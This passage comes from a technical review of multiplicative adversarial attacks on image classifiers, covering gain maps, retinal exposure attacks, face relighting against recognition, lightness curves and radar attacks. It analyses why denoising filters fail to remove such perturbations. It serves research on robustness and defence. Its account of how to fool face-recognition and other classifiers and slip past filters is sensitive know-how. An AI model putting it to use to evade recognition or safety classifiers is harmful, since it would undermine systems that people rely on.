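$$\lambda\, L(Tx, \hat{y}) + 1 - s(x, Tx).$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants, $s$ measures the structural similarity between the original and attacked images, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attack gets. There is no ratio bound, so the factors can be far from 1.

Zamichos and colleagues compared MUAT with two additive universal attacks, UAP and SGD-UAP. UAP accumulates the perturbations that fool individual images, while SGD-UAP follows the gradient over batches of images. They tuned all four attacks to reach similar accuracy, then compared image quality using the squared error, which is the average squared change per pixel, and a similarity score (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images.

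| Dataset and clean accuracy | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 97.73% | MUAT, full | 5.91% | 0.0315 | 0.8306 |
| | MUAT, diagonal | 9.12% | 0.0997 | 0.806 |
| | UAP | 12.5% | 0.1011 | 0.2499 |
| | SGD-UAP | 11.35% | 0.0206 | 0.4030 |
| CIFAR-100, 62.87% | MUAT, full | 15.78% | 0.0935 | 0.8129 |
| | MUAT, diagonal | 14.98% | 0.0642 | 0.8584 |
| | UAP | 17.58% | 0.7958 | 0.3106 |
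| | SGD-UAP | 14.85% | 1.0340 | 0.2132 |
| STL-10, 77.58% | MUAT, full | 19.87% | 0.0383 | 0.6219 |
| | MUAT, diagonal | 21.17% | 0.0244 | 0.773 |
| | UAP | 21.98% | 0.2208 | 0.0934 |
| | SGD-UAP | 21.8% | 0.2079 | 0.1956 |

The accuracy figures show that a single gain map can greatly reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy across a whole dataset. Zamichos and colleagues also conclude that MUAT distorts images less than additive attacks do, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

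Zamichos and colleagues acknowledge that MUAT's training objective rewards structural similarity, which partly explains its higher SSIM scores. Neither additive attack had such a term, so a fairer test would give all of them the same objective. SSIM also favours gain maps on MNIST because most of a digit image is black. Even a faint pattern added to those black areas lowers the score sharply, and a gain map cannot change black pixels.

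The result on MNIST is different when measured by squared error. SGD-UAP has the lowest error, 0.0206, which is less than a quarter of the 0.0997 for the diagonal version's learned gain map. The diagonal version's error is close to the average of about 0.11 that an attacker would get by erasing the digits, setting every pixel to zero. The high SSIM makes outright erasure unlikely, but the strokes must change a lot if the errors are on the stated scale from 0 to 1.

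That scale is doubtful, at least for CIFAR-100. The mean squared error between two images with pixels from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1, yet SGD-UAP's error is 1.0340. UAP's 0.7958 is barely more plausible, since it would require the typical pixel to change by 0.89, almost from black to white. Perhaps the errors were computed on standardised pixels, or the additive attacks pushed pixels outside the valid range. In either case, the errors cannot be compared with the usual limits, such as 8/255.

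The results on STL-10, a set of 96 by 96 pixel photographs, best support the claim, because both versions of MUAT have far lower errors there than the additive attacks and none of the values is impossible. But if the scale is right, the diagonal version's error of 0.0244 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.16, or 40/255, which is far larger than the changes MultAV allows.

Zamichos and colleagues suggest using MUAT to protect privacy, for example by hiding faces from automatic recognition while letting trusted people restore the images. An outsider should therefore find it hard to work out $T$. Subtracting an original image from its attacked copy immediately reveals an additive universal pattern. But when Zamichos and colleagues tried to recover a full matrix on MNIST from between 1 and 784 pairs of original and attacked images, they needed almost 784 to restore accuracy to about its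 level before the attack.

The diagonal version doesn't have this protection. Dividing an attacked pixel by the original gives the factor, so one pair of images is enough to recover the gain map wherever the original pixel is not black and the attacked pixel has not been clipped at the maximum value. A second image that is bright in other places fills in more of the gaps. Rounding makes the estimate less precise for dark pixels. If a stored value of 200 becomes 240, the factor is within about 0.003 of 1.2, but if 5 becomes 6, it could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3.

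### Exposure changes on retinal images

A gain map whose factor can be chosen freely at every pixel usually looks like noise, and no camera setting or lamp would produce it. Some researchers therefore restrict attacks to changes that could plausibly occur in a photograph. *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery* (Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers that grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Uneven exposure is common in these photographs because light enters and leaves through the pupil and reflects around inside the eye.

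They began with a plain gain map $E$ under the limit $\|E - 1\|_p < \varepsilon$. They rejected it because it produced visible grain, whereas real exposure changes smoothly across the retina, and because, they argued, it would transfer poorly to other networks.

Their replacement, bracketed exposure fusion (BEF), copies a photographer's technique of taking one picture at several exposures and blending the results:

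1. Make several copies of the image and multiply each by $2^{e_i}$, with positive $e_i$ for brighter copies and negative $e_i$ for darker ones.
2. Split each copy into a Laplacian pyramid, a stack of layers that separates fine detail from progressively coarser structure and adds up to the original image.
3. Blend the copies layer by layer, using weight maps that sum to 1 at each position.
4. Add the blended layers together, classify the result, and adjust the weights along the sign of the gradient to raise the loss. Repeat from step 3.

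Without the pyramid, BEF is exactly a gain map, because the blended image is $x \odot \sum_i W_i 2^{e_i}$. For example, if a pixel's weights are 0.6 for a copy brightened by half a stop and 0.4 for a copy darkened by half a stop, the pixel is multiplied by $0.6 \times 1.414 + 0.4 \times 0.707 \approx 1.13$.

With the pyramid, each layer has its own gain map, so the combined attack is no longer strictly multiplicative. Suppose a black pixel is the sum of a coarse value of 0.3 and a detail value of −0.3. If the attack multiplies only the coarse layer by 1.1, the pixel becomes 0.03, which is slightly gray. Multiplying the original pixel directly would have left it black.

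A third version, convolutional BEF (CBEF), replaces each weight with a small filter, so each pixel in a layer also depends on its neighbours. CBEF resembles a gain map even less, because it can blur and sharpen.

Cheng and colleagues tested the attacks on EyePACS, a large public set of retinal photographs, with three networks fine-tuned for grading. BEF and CBEF both succeeded on at least 98% of images in the white-box setting. BEF also kept the images closest to the originals, with an SSIM of at least 0.97. The highest SSIM among six additive attacks was 0.95. CBEF reached at most 0.7 and tended to overexpose the picture.

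The transfer results are evidence against the second reason for rejecting plain gain maps. The table gives the percentage success rates of transfer attacks between the three networks. The additive attack is an iterated fast gradient sign method with a limit of 32/255.

| Computed on → tested on | BEF without pyramid (plain gain map) | BEF with pyramid | CBEF | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → MobileNet | 45.2 | 9.5 | 84.6 | 14.3 |
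| ResNet50 → EfficientNet | 45.7 | 10.9 | 81.8 | 15.2 |
| MobileNet → ResNet50 | 46.2 | 7.8 | 37.0 | 47.4 |
| MobileNet → EfficientNet | 65.7 | 8.1 | 82.9 | 21.6 |
| EfficientNet → ResNet50 | 64.0 | 9.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| EfficientNet → MobileNet | 80.9 | 8.7 | 47.1 | 21.9 |

On average, the plain gain map succeeded in 58% of cases, almost as often as CBEF at 60%, while smooth BEF succeeded in only 9%. BEF therefore transferred badly because it was smooth, not because it was multiplicative. Deeper pyramids also weakened the white-box attack. With five layers, its success rate on EfficientNet fell from 100% to 84.2%.

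These figures don't prove that plain gain maps transfer better than additive patterns of the same size. Cheng and colleagues used the same step size for each pyramid depth but did not report image-quality scores for the version without a pyramid, which may have changed the images much more.

### Relighting faces

The smoothest strictly multiplicative attack comes from Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*. They treat the face as a matte surface, so each pixel is the fraction of light that the skin reflects times the shading at that point. The shading $f(N, \ell)$ depends on the direction $N$ that the skin faces and on the lighting $\ell$, which nine numbers describe. Changing the lighting to $\ell'$ gives

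$$x' = \frac{f(N, \ell')}{f(N, \ell)} \odot x.$$

The reflectance cancels out, so the attacker needs only an estimate of the face's shape and the original lighting. The ratio of new to original shading is a gain map, but the attacker can't set its factors separately and can choose only nine lighting numbers. The attack takes ten gradient steps to make the recognition network's output for the relit face as different as possible from its output for the original, and limits the change in each lighting number to $\varepsilon$. This limit doesn't bound the factor at each pixel, because a small change in lighting can produce a large factor where the original shading is close to zero.

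Zhang and colleagues measured recognition by AUC, the probability that two photographs of the same person get a higher similarity score than two photographs of different people. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Using CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they computed the attack on one network, FaceNet, and also tested the results on another, ArcFace.

| Lighting limit $\varepsilon$ | FaceNet, random relighting | FaceNet, adversarial relighting | ArcFace, transferred attack |
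|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.9965 | 0.9965 | 0.9459 |
| 0.1 | 0.9962 | 0.9946 | 0.9374 |
| 0.2 | 0.9953 | 0.9841 | 0.9168 |
| 0.4 | 0.9928 | 0.8952 | 0.8394 |
| 0.8 | 0.9506 | 0.7245 | 0.7300 |

Small lighting changes hardly affected FaceNet, even when the attacker chose them. At the largest limit, adversarial relighting was far more harmful than random relighting, and most of the damage carried over to ArcFace. But a standard score for unnatural appearance also rose from 33.48 to 44.68. Relighting, which has only nine adjustable numbers, evidently gives the attacker much less power for the same visible change than a separate factor for each pixel, although there is no direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues left out additive attacks because they considered it unfair to compare an attack that adjusts nine numbers with one that adjusts thousands.

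In a faster variant, one network predicts the harmful lighting and another generates the relit face. The second network can change the image in ways that multiplying it by a ratio of shadings would not, so this variant isn't strictly multiplicative. It lowered FaceNet's AUC on CelebA only to about 0.963, but ArcFace's to about 0.855.

Zhang and colleagues also reproduced one attack with a real lamp. A robotic arm moved a bulb until the light on a volunteer's face matched the computed lighting. FaceNet's similarity score between the volunteer and a reference photograph fell from 0.7099 to 0.3107 in the computed image, but only to 0.5896 in the photograph taken under the lamp, which is less than a third of the computed drop. Because the test used a single volunteer, it shows only that the attack can have some physical effect.

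### Lightness curves

Relighting multiplies neighbouring pixels by similar factors. *ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) instead treats all pixels of equal lightness the same way, wherever they are in the image. The attack converts the image to LAB, which has one channel for lightness and two for colour. It then passes the lightness channel through a curve made of 64 straight segments and adjusts their slopes by gradient steps to cause a wrong prediction.

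This is a tone curve rather than a free gain map, so two equally light pixels always end up equally light. The attack also has no ratio bound, and changing LAB lightness alone doesn't generally multiply a coloured pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor.

The first version of the attack required the curve to rise throughout, so that lighter pixels stayed lighter. It fooled a ResNet50 on 84.33% of a sample of 3,000 ImageNet photographs. Gamma correction also uses a rising curve, so this result suggests that ordinary-looking tonal changes can fool a classifier if an attacker chooses them. Huang and colleagues then let the curve fall as well as rise and started it from random slopes, which raised success to 99.04% but made the images look strange. Their final version, which keeps lightness within the original image's range and discourages flat segments because they merge similar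 shades, succeeded on 97.53% of images.

The final lightness attack had similar success rates on three other ImageNet networks (96.19% to 99.14%) and on three scene-recognition networks (96.43% to 98.95%). In transfer tests between the ImageNet networks, it succeeded on 19% to 45% of images. PGD at 2/255 reached only 4% to 7%, while an additive attack designed for transfer reached 24% to 43% at 4/255. But the lightness attack changed the images much more. On ResNet50, the perceptual distance between its images and the originals was 0.124, compared with 0.005 for PGD and 0.051 for the transfer attack.

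Huang and colleagues also photographed 50 real objects, computed an attack with a simpler 16-segment curve, and rearranged the lamps by hand to imitate it. The new photographs fooled the classifier in 80% of cases. Moving a lamp changes shadows and highlights in ways that a tone curve can't, so the physical images only approximated the computed ones. There was also no control in which someone rearranged the lamps at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the computed attack.

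### Speckle and radar

Speckle inspired MultAV, so radar would seem a natural place to look for multiplicative attacks. The attacks on radar classifiers that use speckle turn out to be additive, however. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM*, model each radar pixel as the true reflectivity times a random speckle factor. They use this model only while computing gradients:

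1. With probability 0.5, smooth the current image with a Lee filter, a standard filter for removing speckle, and multiply the result by fresh random speckle.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on this altered image and combine it with gradients from earlier rounds.
3. Add or subtract a fixed amount at each pixel of the attacked image, according to the sign of the combined gradient.
4. Keep every pixel within 0.06 of its original value.

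The perturbation that reaches the classifier is therefore an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ pattern. The random speckle is used to improve transfer. Wan and colleagues argue that radar classifiers overfit to the grain of particular images, so an attack that relies on the same grain fails on other networks. Repeatedly changing the speckle pushes the attack towards features that networks share.

They tested this on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. In one experiment they computed each attack on nine networks together and then tried it on a tenth. Their method succeeded on 62% to 92% of images, depending on the tenth network, and averaged 77%, compared with 62% for the best earlier attack. The method also includes a new optimiser and a different way of averaging gradients, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the speckle step. On a second dataset, of ships, success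 ranged from 62% to 88%, but the test set had only 86 images and the networks' clean accuracy was only about 70%.

Other radar attacks imitate objects that someone could place in the scene. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) simulates the echoes of small reflectors and adds them to the image. On average across eight networks, one simulated reflector fooled the classifier in 53.7% of cases, two in 77.1% and three in 87.2%. This attack is additive because a reflector adds its own echo without changing the vehicle's echoes. Peng and colleagues also class an earlier attack that manipulated speckle patterns as one of the usual norm-bounded methods.

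*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) extends the reflector idea to an attacker who doesn't know the radar's viewing angle. Four simulated reflectors fooled one radar classifier, AConvNet, in 69.1% of cases. Its review of the field found no physical demonstration of an attack on this kind of radar system, so all the published success rates come from simulation. A material that absorbs radar waves would be closer to a multiplicative attack than a reflector is, since it would weaken existing echoes instead of adding new ones. It could only darken the surfaces it covered, and the attacker could choose where to place it but couldn't set a separate factor for each pixel.

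## Why can blurring and non-local means leave a multiplicative attack in place?

Blurring leaves a multiplicative attack in place when the factors that multiply the pixels change slowly across the image. Non-local means leaves one in place when every repeat of a patch is multiplied by the same factors. Smooth or repeating added patterns also survive these filters, so multiplication alone doesn't explain the weakness. It does make filtering harder, though, because it changes bright areas more than dark ones, and most filters use a single strength setting for the whole image. The numbers below for ripples, stripes and random factors are calculations on simple test patterns, while the measurements come from additive attacks and random noise.

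### What a denoising filter assumes

The usual model of a noisy image is $v = u + n$, where $u$ is the clean image and $n$ is white noise, random values that are independent from pixel to pixel. *Image Denoising Methods. A New Nonlocal Principle* (Buades, Coll and Morel, 2010) reviews the main filters and finds that they all rely on the assumption that the noise oscillates quickly while the image is smooth, or made of smooth pieces. A filter keeps the smooth part and discards the rest. The paper calls this hazardous, because many fine structures in images oscillate as fast as noise does, and white noise also has slow components.

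A gain map can violate this noise model because the attacker chooses the factors, which need not be independent of each other, and because the resulting change is larger at bright pixels.

The simplest gain map multiplies every pixel by the same factor $k$, and none of the filters discussed here can remove it. Blurring or median filtering $kx$ gives exactly $k$ times the result for the original image $x$. The other filters give $k$ times the result of applying a slightly weaker or stronger filter to $x$, with the strength setting shifted by only 4% if $k$ is 1.04. This is reasonable, since a slightly brighter photograph is as plausible a clean image as the original.

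### Gaussian blur

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings:

$$(G_\sigma * x)_i = \sum_j G_\sigma(i-j)\,x_j, \qquad G_\sigma(i-j) \propto e^{-|i-j|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The weights sum to 1, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the blur in pixels. Independent noise values partly cancel in the average. Buades and colleagues derive the factor by which the blur multiplies the standard deviation of white noise. In this notation, it is $1/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$, which is 0.28 for $\sigma = 1$.

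For a gain map $m$, the blurred image splits into two terms:

$$(G_\sigma * (m \odot x))_i = m_i\,(G_\sigma * x)_i + \sum_j G_\sigma(i-j)\,(m_j - m_i)\,x_j.$$

The first term is the blurred clean image multiplied by the attacker's factor. The second is small if the factors near pixel $i$ are close to $m_i$. A smooth gain map therefore passes through almost unchanged, whatever the image contains. For example, if the factors rise and fall by 4% in a ripple that repeats every 32 pixels, neighbouring factors differ by less than 0.008, and with $\sigma = 1$ the second term is at most about 0.6% of the brightest pixel value.

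On a flat area, a blur keeps a fraction $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/T^2}$ of a ripple with period $T$:

| Blur width $\sigma$ | Period 4 | Period 8 | Period 16 | Period 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 29% | 73% | 93% | 98% |
| 2 pixels | 1% | 29% | 73% | 93% |
| 4 pixels | 0% | 1% | 29% | 73% |
| 8 pixels | 0% | 0% | 1% | 29% |

A blur with $\sigma = 1$ reduces a 4% ripple of period 32 only to 3.9%, but it reduces one of period 4 to 1.2%. It shrinks an added ripple of the same period by the same fraction, so blurring weakens fine-grained multiplicative patterns much as it weakens fine-grained additive ones.

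Blurring can affect multiplicative and additive attacks differently on textured areas. Suppose stripes one pixel wide alternate between 0.75 and 0.25. If the attacker multiplies the bright stripes by 1.04 and divides the dark ones by 1.04, they become 0.78 and about 0.24. A blur wide enough to merge the stripes then produces a grey of 0.51 instead of 0.50. The same blur would completely cancel an additive pattern that raised one set of stripes and lowered the other by the same amount. However, brightening all the stripes by 4% would produce 0.52 after the blur, so the fine multiplicative pattern has no advantage over a smooth one.

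Requiring a smooth gain map also weakens the attack. A free gain map can raise the loss by roughly $(c-1)\sum_i |g_i x_i|$. Suppose the attacker must use one factor for each 8 by 8 block of a grey image, and the products $g_i x_i$ behave like independent random numbers with mean zero. Most contributions within a block then cancel, and the loss rises only an eighth as much. The attacker would need a ratio bound of roughly 1.3 instead of 1.04 to make up the difference. Real gradients are not independent, so the attack could weaken by more or less than this. But a blur can still help a defender by forcing the attacker to make larger changes.

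### Smooth additive attacks

Published additive attacks allow a partial test of the argument about smoothness. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, define smoothness by how little a filter changes a perturbation, which is also what decides whether the perturbation survives a blur. If $C_\alpha(p)$ is the perturbation $p$ after smoothing with strength $\alpha$, their measure is

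$$-\int_0^\infty e^{-\alpha}\,|C_\alpha(p) - p|\,d\alpha.$$

The exponential gives mild smoothing the most weight. Values closer to zero mean a smoother perturbation. Halving a perturbation also halves the measure, so a comparison between attacks has to control for their strength. Duhme and colleagues set each attack's limit aiming to reduce the network's accuracy to a third of its clean accuracy.

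Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, built an attack whose perturbations can be made as smooth as the attacker likes. It works as follows:

1. Run DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change of class, to find a nearby misclassified image and the direction that crosses the border between the two classes most directly.
2. Blur that direction with a Gaussian of width $\sigma_g$.
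3. Move the image along the blurred direction until it reaches the estimated border.
4. If any pixel leaves the valid range, spread the correction over its neighbours, because cutting off single pixels would create sharp edges. Repeat from step 1 until the prediction changes.

On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled undefended networks on every image when $\sigma_g$ was at most 8.4, and on half of the images when $\sigma_g$ was 32.8. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so at $\sigma_g = 32.8$ the attack adds nearly the same amount to every pixel of a colour channel, and blurring would not remove that change.

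However, these perturbations were large. Even with $\sigma_g = 2$, their average $\ell_2$ size on CIFAR-10 was 1.60, compared with about 0.2 for DeepFool and the usual benchmark limit of 0.5. Dabouei and colleagues attribute the larger size to the fine-grained structure of network gradients. The blurred direction points partly away from the border, so the attack must go further to reach it.

They also tested defended versions of a CIFAR-10 network, using attacks computed without knowledge of the defence. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded. The ordinary attack is an iterated fast gradient sign method. HGD is a network trained to remove adversarial noise from images, and MagNet uses a network that reconstructs its input to resemble natural images.

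| Defence | Ordinary attack | Smooth, $\sigma_g = 1$ | Smooth, $\sigma_g = 3$ | Smooth, $\sigma_g = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 9.3 | 43.7 | 57.2 | 66.2 |
| MagNet | 10.7 | 46.4 | 65.5 | 52.6 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 21.0 | 57.2 | 67.3 | 72.8 |

The first two rows fit the idea that denoisers fail to remove smooth perturbations. But adversarial training doesn't filter the image, and its failure rate rose by a similar number of percentage points. The smooth perturbations may have succeeded partly because they were larger or because they differed from the attacks used in training. Separating these explanations would require an experiment with perturbations of equal size.

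Ordinary attacks also have a smooth component that a filter that removes fine detail would miss. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) took PGD perturbations computed for 10,000 ImageNet photographs and split each perturbation into a coarse band and three bands of finer detail. They deleted one band and added the rest to the untouched photograph. This imitates a denoiser that removes part of the attack without harming the image.

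With a limit of 8/255, removing the coarse band raised accuracy only to 2%, and removing any one of the fine bands left it at 0%. With a limit of 1/255, accuracy was 18% after removing the coarse band and at most 2% after removing any one of the fine bands. Niu and colleagues also found that removing all three fine bands was not enough, whereas removing the coarse band and two fine ones raised accuracy to 70% to 72%. A filter that removes only fine detail is therefore unlikely to stop even an ordinary PGD attack, let alone one designed to be smooth.

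### Non-local means

Buades and colleagues define non-local means, the average over pixels with similar surroundings, as

$$\mathrm{NL}(v)_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z_i}\,e^{-d_{ij}^2/h^2},$$

where $d_{ij}^2$ measures the squared difference between the patches around pixels $i$ and $j$. The constant $Z_i$ makes the weights sum to 1, and $h$ sets the filter's strength. With a larger $h$, less similar patches contribute to the average.

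The formula suits additive white noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Such noise increases the expected value of $d_{ij}^2$ by $2\sigma^2$ for every pair of separate patches, bright or dark, so on average the most similar patches remain the most similar. The same value of $h$ can therefore work for the whole image.

Random factors don't have this property. Suppose each pixel in two identical flat patches is multiplied at random by 0.96 or 1.04. The expected mean squared difference between the patches is $2 \times 0.04^2 b^2$, where $b$ is their brightness. This is 0.0026 at a brightness of 0.9 and 0.00003 at 0.1. With $h = 0.04$, pairs at these distances get weights of about 0.20 and 0.98 before normalisation. Two clean dark patches with brightnesses of 0.08 and 0.12 get a weight of 0.37, so the filter gives more weight to this pair of different patches than to two bright patches that were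 identical before the attack.

Adjusting the formula for a known noise level doesn't solve this. Buades, Coll and Morel (2011), in *Non-Local Means Denoising*, published an implementation with weights

$$e^{-\max(d_{ij}^2 - 2\sigma^2,\,0)/h^2},$$

where $h$ is a fixed multiple of $\sigma$, such as $0.40\sigma$ for grey images with light noise. Factors of 0.96 and 1.04 produce a standard deviation of 0.036 at a brightness of 0.9 and 0.004 at 0.1, but the implementation needs a single $\sigma$. If the defender chooses 0.036, a flat patch at 0.10 gets averaged at full weight with one at 0.15, which erases dark detail. If the defender chooses 0.004, typical matches in the bright area get weights of practically zero. The filter then relies on the few patches whose random factors happen to agree, so averaging them removes little.

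### When many matching patches help

Low weights matter less than these figures suggest, because the filter normalises them. The 2011 implementation compares each pixel with others in a 21 by 21 window, so a pixel in a flat area has 440 possible matches. If each match has a weight of 0.20 and the pixel itself has a weight of 1, only about 5% of the random change remains after averaging, which is practically the same as with weights of 0.98. With just three matches, 66% remains at the lower weight and 50% at the higher one. The brightness problem therefore mainly affects details that have few matches nearby. This calculation treats the weights as fixed, although in practice they favour patches with similar noise.

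Buades and colleagues also prove a general result that covers multiplicative white noise. They assume that a large enough image contains many similar patches for every detail, and that distant regions are nearly independent. Under these assumptions, as the image grows, non-local means approaches the estimate of a pixel from its surroundings that has the lowest expected squared error. The theorem allows noise of the form $n_1 + g(u)\,n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent white noises and $g$ can be any function of the clean pixel $u$. When $g(u) = u$, adding the second term is the same as multiplying each pixel by a random factor.

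Other versions of the filter adapt the patch comparison to the noise. *Iterative Weighted Maximum Likelihood Denoising With Probabilistic Patch-Based Weights* (Deledalle, Denis and Tupin, 2009) reported good results on speckle with weights based on the noise model. Taking the logarithm of the image before filtering would also make random factors equally strong at every brightness.

### Patterns that repeat

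These corrections and the theorem depend on randomness, and an attacker's factors are not random. Suppose every patch that matches the one around pixel $i$ has the same factor $m$ at its centre. The filtered value is then

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,m\,u_j = m \sum_j w_{ij}\,u_j,$$

so the factor survives the average, however many matches there are. If the attacker changes every copy of a patch in the same way, the copies still match each other perfectly.

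For example, suppose an attacker multiplies alternate columns of a flat area by 1.04 and 0.96. Patches an even number of columns apart are identical and get full weight, while patches an odd number apart differ at every pixel. At a brightness of 0.9, that difference is 0.072, which gives a weight of only 0.04 when $h = 0.04$. Non-local means in a 21 by 21 window therefore preserves the stripes as it would texture, keeping 93% of their contrast, while a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 1$ would keep about 1%.

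At a brightness of 0.1, the same filter keeps only 7% of the stripes' contrast, because the stripes are now faint compared with $h$. Added stripes of 4/255 would keep 34% of their contrast at either brightness. Both kinds of stripes survive because they repeat, but how much of the multiplicative stripes' contrast remains also depends on brightness.

Buades and colleagues say non-local means works best on periodic images, because every patch has many close copies. The same repetition helps a periodic attack survive the filter. The lightness-curve attack by Huang and colleagues also repeats automatically, because it changes equally light pixels in the same way.

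An attacker who chooses every factor separately has no particular reason to repeat a pattern. Forcing the factors to repeat would weaken the attack, much as forcing them to be smooth does. An adaptive attack could search for the best compromise between strength and surviving the filter by computing its gradient through the filter.

Smooth gain maps can also pass through non-local means, because matching patches within the search window have similar factors. The maps must be smoother than those that survive a mild blur, because the search window is wide. In a flat, dark area, where all patches get nearly equal weight, the filter keeps about 43% of a ripple with a period of 32 pixels and 96% of one with a period of 128 pixels. The longer ripple fits in a large photograph but not in a CIFAR-10 image.

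### Median, bilateral and total-variation filters

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it. It works best against isolated wrong values, such as a single white dot on a dark surface. If a gain map brightens a flat area steadily from left to right, the middle value in each window is the value the centre pixel already has, so the filter changes nothing.

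A median filter can also fail to remove fine random factors. If half of the pixels in a flat area are multiplied by 0.96 and half by 1.04, the median of a 3 by 3 window is always one of the two resulting values, never the true brightness between them, so every pixel still differs from the original by 4%. However, about 36% of the pixels switch from one factor to the other, which disrupts a carefully chosen pattern.

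A bilateral filter averages pixels that are close together and similar in value. It multiplies the Gaussian weights of an ordinary blur by a second weight, such as $e^{-(x_i-x_j)^2/h^2}$, which keeps it from averaging across strong edges. The filter resembles non-local means with single-pixel patches, and it also uses the same $h$ at every brightness. In a wide window with $h = 0.04$, it would keep about 92% of random ±4% changes at a brightness of 0.9, because it mostly averages pixels that were multiplied by the same factor. At a brightness of 0.1, it would keep only about 2%.

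Filters that preserve edges can also preserve the edges within a perturbation. A smooth gain map $m$ changes the image $x$ by $x \odot (m-1)$, which varies slowly within each object and jumps at the object's edges. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes additive perturbations with a similar shape. At each step, the method smooths the perturbation between neighbouring pixels that have similar values in the original image, so the perturbation stays smooth on a plain background but can change sharply at an outline.

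This constraint affected two existing attacks differently. With the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small successful perturbation, smoothing reduced the average $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation on an ImageNet network from 4.91 to 3.00, while success stayed at 99%. With an $\ell_2$ version of PGD, smoothing increased the size from 1.80 to 2.10 and lowered success from 100% to 96%. An extra constraint can't improve the best possible attack, so the original Carlini and Wagner search had probably stopped short of the best solution.

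Zhang and colleagues then placed a bilateral filter in front of the network and reused attacks computed without it. Smoothing the perturbations did not help the attacks survive the filter. PGD succeeded on 100% of images and its smoothed version on 95%, with perturbations of almost equal size. The Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on 82% and its smoothed version on 68%, though the smoothed perturbations were much smaller.

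This is only weak evidence against the argument about smoothness, because the filter was so mild that unsmoothed attacks could pass through it too. Its spatial width was 0.5 pixels, and a plain blur of that width would keep roughly three quarters of the amplitude of a ripple with a period of 4 pixels.

Total-variation denoising looks for an image with few rises and falls that stays close to the noisy one. It minimises

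$$\mathrm{TV}(u) + \lambda \sum_i (v_i - u_i)^2,$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(u)$ adds up the size of the brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. The method suits images made of smooth objects with clean outlines. It removes narrow bumps more readily than wide ones, because flattening a wide bump changes more pixels for the same reduction in $\mathrm{TV}$.

For a pattern of parallel stripes $w$ pixels wide, the total variation filter moves each stripe towards the average by $1/(\lambda w)$, and stripes that differ from the average by less than this disappear. With $\lambda = 0.04$ on the 0 to 255 scale, which Buades and colleagues used in one test, 4% stripes that are 16 pixels wide keep 83% of their contrast at a brightness of 0.9 and disappear at 0.1. Stripes two pixels wide disappear at both brightnesses. Total variation is therefore better than non-local means at removing fine repeating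 patterns, but it also leaves wide patterns in bright areas.

### The cost of stronger filtering

A defender could filter harder, but this would also remove image detail. A Gaussian blur needs $\sigma = 8$ to reduce a ripple with a period of 32 pixels to 29% of its original amplitude. The same blur keeps less than 1% of any image detail with a period of 16 pixels. On a 32 by 32 image, it would leave little more than broad patches of colour.

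Non-local means has a similar problem. With $h = 0.04$, matching patches get a weight of 0.98 at a brightness of 0.1. The defender would have to raise $h$ to 0.36 to give them the same weight at a brightness of 0.9. Two flat patches with brightnesses of 0.5 and 0.7 would then get a weight of about 0.73, so the filter would average together objects that a person can easily tell apart.

Tests with random noise show that the loss of detail can cancel much of the benefit of denoising. Buades and colleagues added white noise with a mean squared size of 64, on the 0 to 255 scale, to a photograph of a boat. Gaussian blur reduced the error only to 53, because it damaged the picture almost as much as it reduced the noise. Non-local means reduced the error to 23. Both errors are larger than the mean squared size of an additive attack at 4/255, which is at most 16, so with the settings used for the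 boat, either filter could change the image more than the attack did. However, squared error doesn't measure what matters to a classifier, and a defender could choose a weaker setting for a weaker attack.

Niu and colleagues measured the damage to classification directly using JPEG compression, which discards fine detail much as a filter does. Compressing unattacked ImageNet photographs lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78.9% to 75.1%. Retraining the classifier on processed images could recover part of the loss, but it can't restore detail that the filter has removed.

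## What happens when denoising defences are tested against these attacks?

Adding denoising blocks to a video classifier lowered its accuracy under Lo and Patel's gain-map attack. The blocks also lowered its accuracy on unattacked clips, so the experiment doesn't show that multiplicative attacks defeat denoising. The evidence from additive attacks is clearer. Filters placed in front of an ordinary classifier have offered almost no protection against attackers who take them into account. But filters built into adversarially trained networks have raised accuracy under attack by a few percentage points.

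### Non-local means inside the network

Xie, Wu and colleagues, in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, added blocks to a network to suppress the disturbance that an attack causes in its features. Each block works in three steps:

1. Replace the features at each position with a weighted average of the features at all positions, giving more weight to similar ones.
2. Pass the result through a 1×1 convolution, a learned layer that mixes the features at each position.
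3. Add the result to the block's original input, so that the network keeps details that the averaging would erase.

In the best-performing version, the average at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C_i}\sum_j e^{\theta(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}\;x_j,$$

where $x_j$ holds the $d$ features at position $j$, $\theta$ and $\phi$ are learned transformations, and $C_i$ makes the weights sum to 1. Ordinary non-local means compares patches by a fixed formula, whereas here the network learns which positions count as alike.

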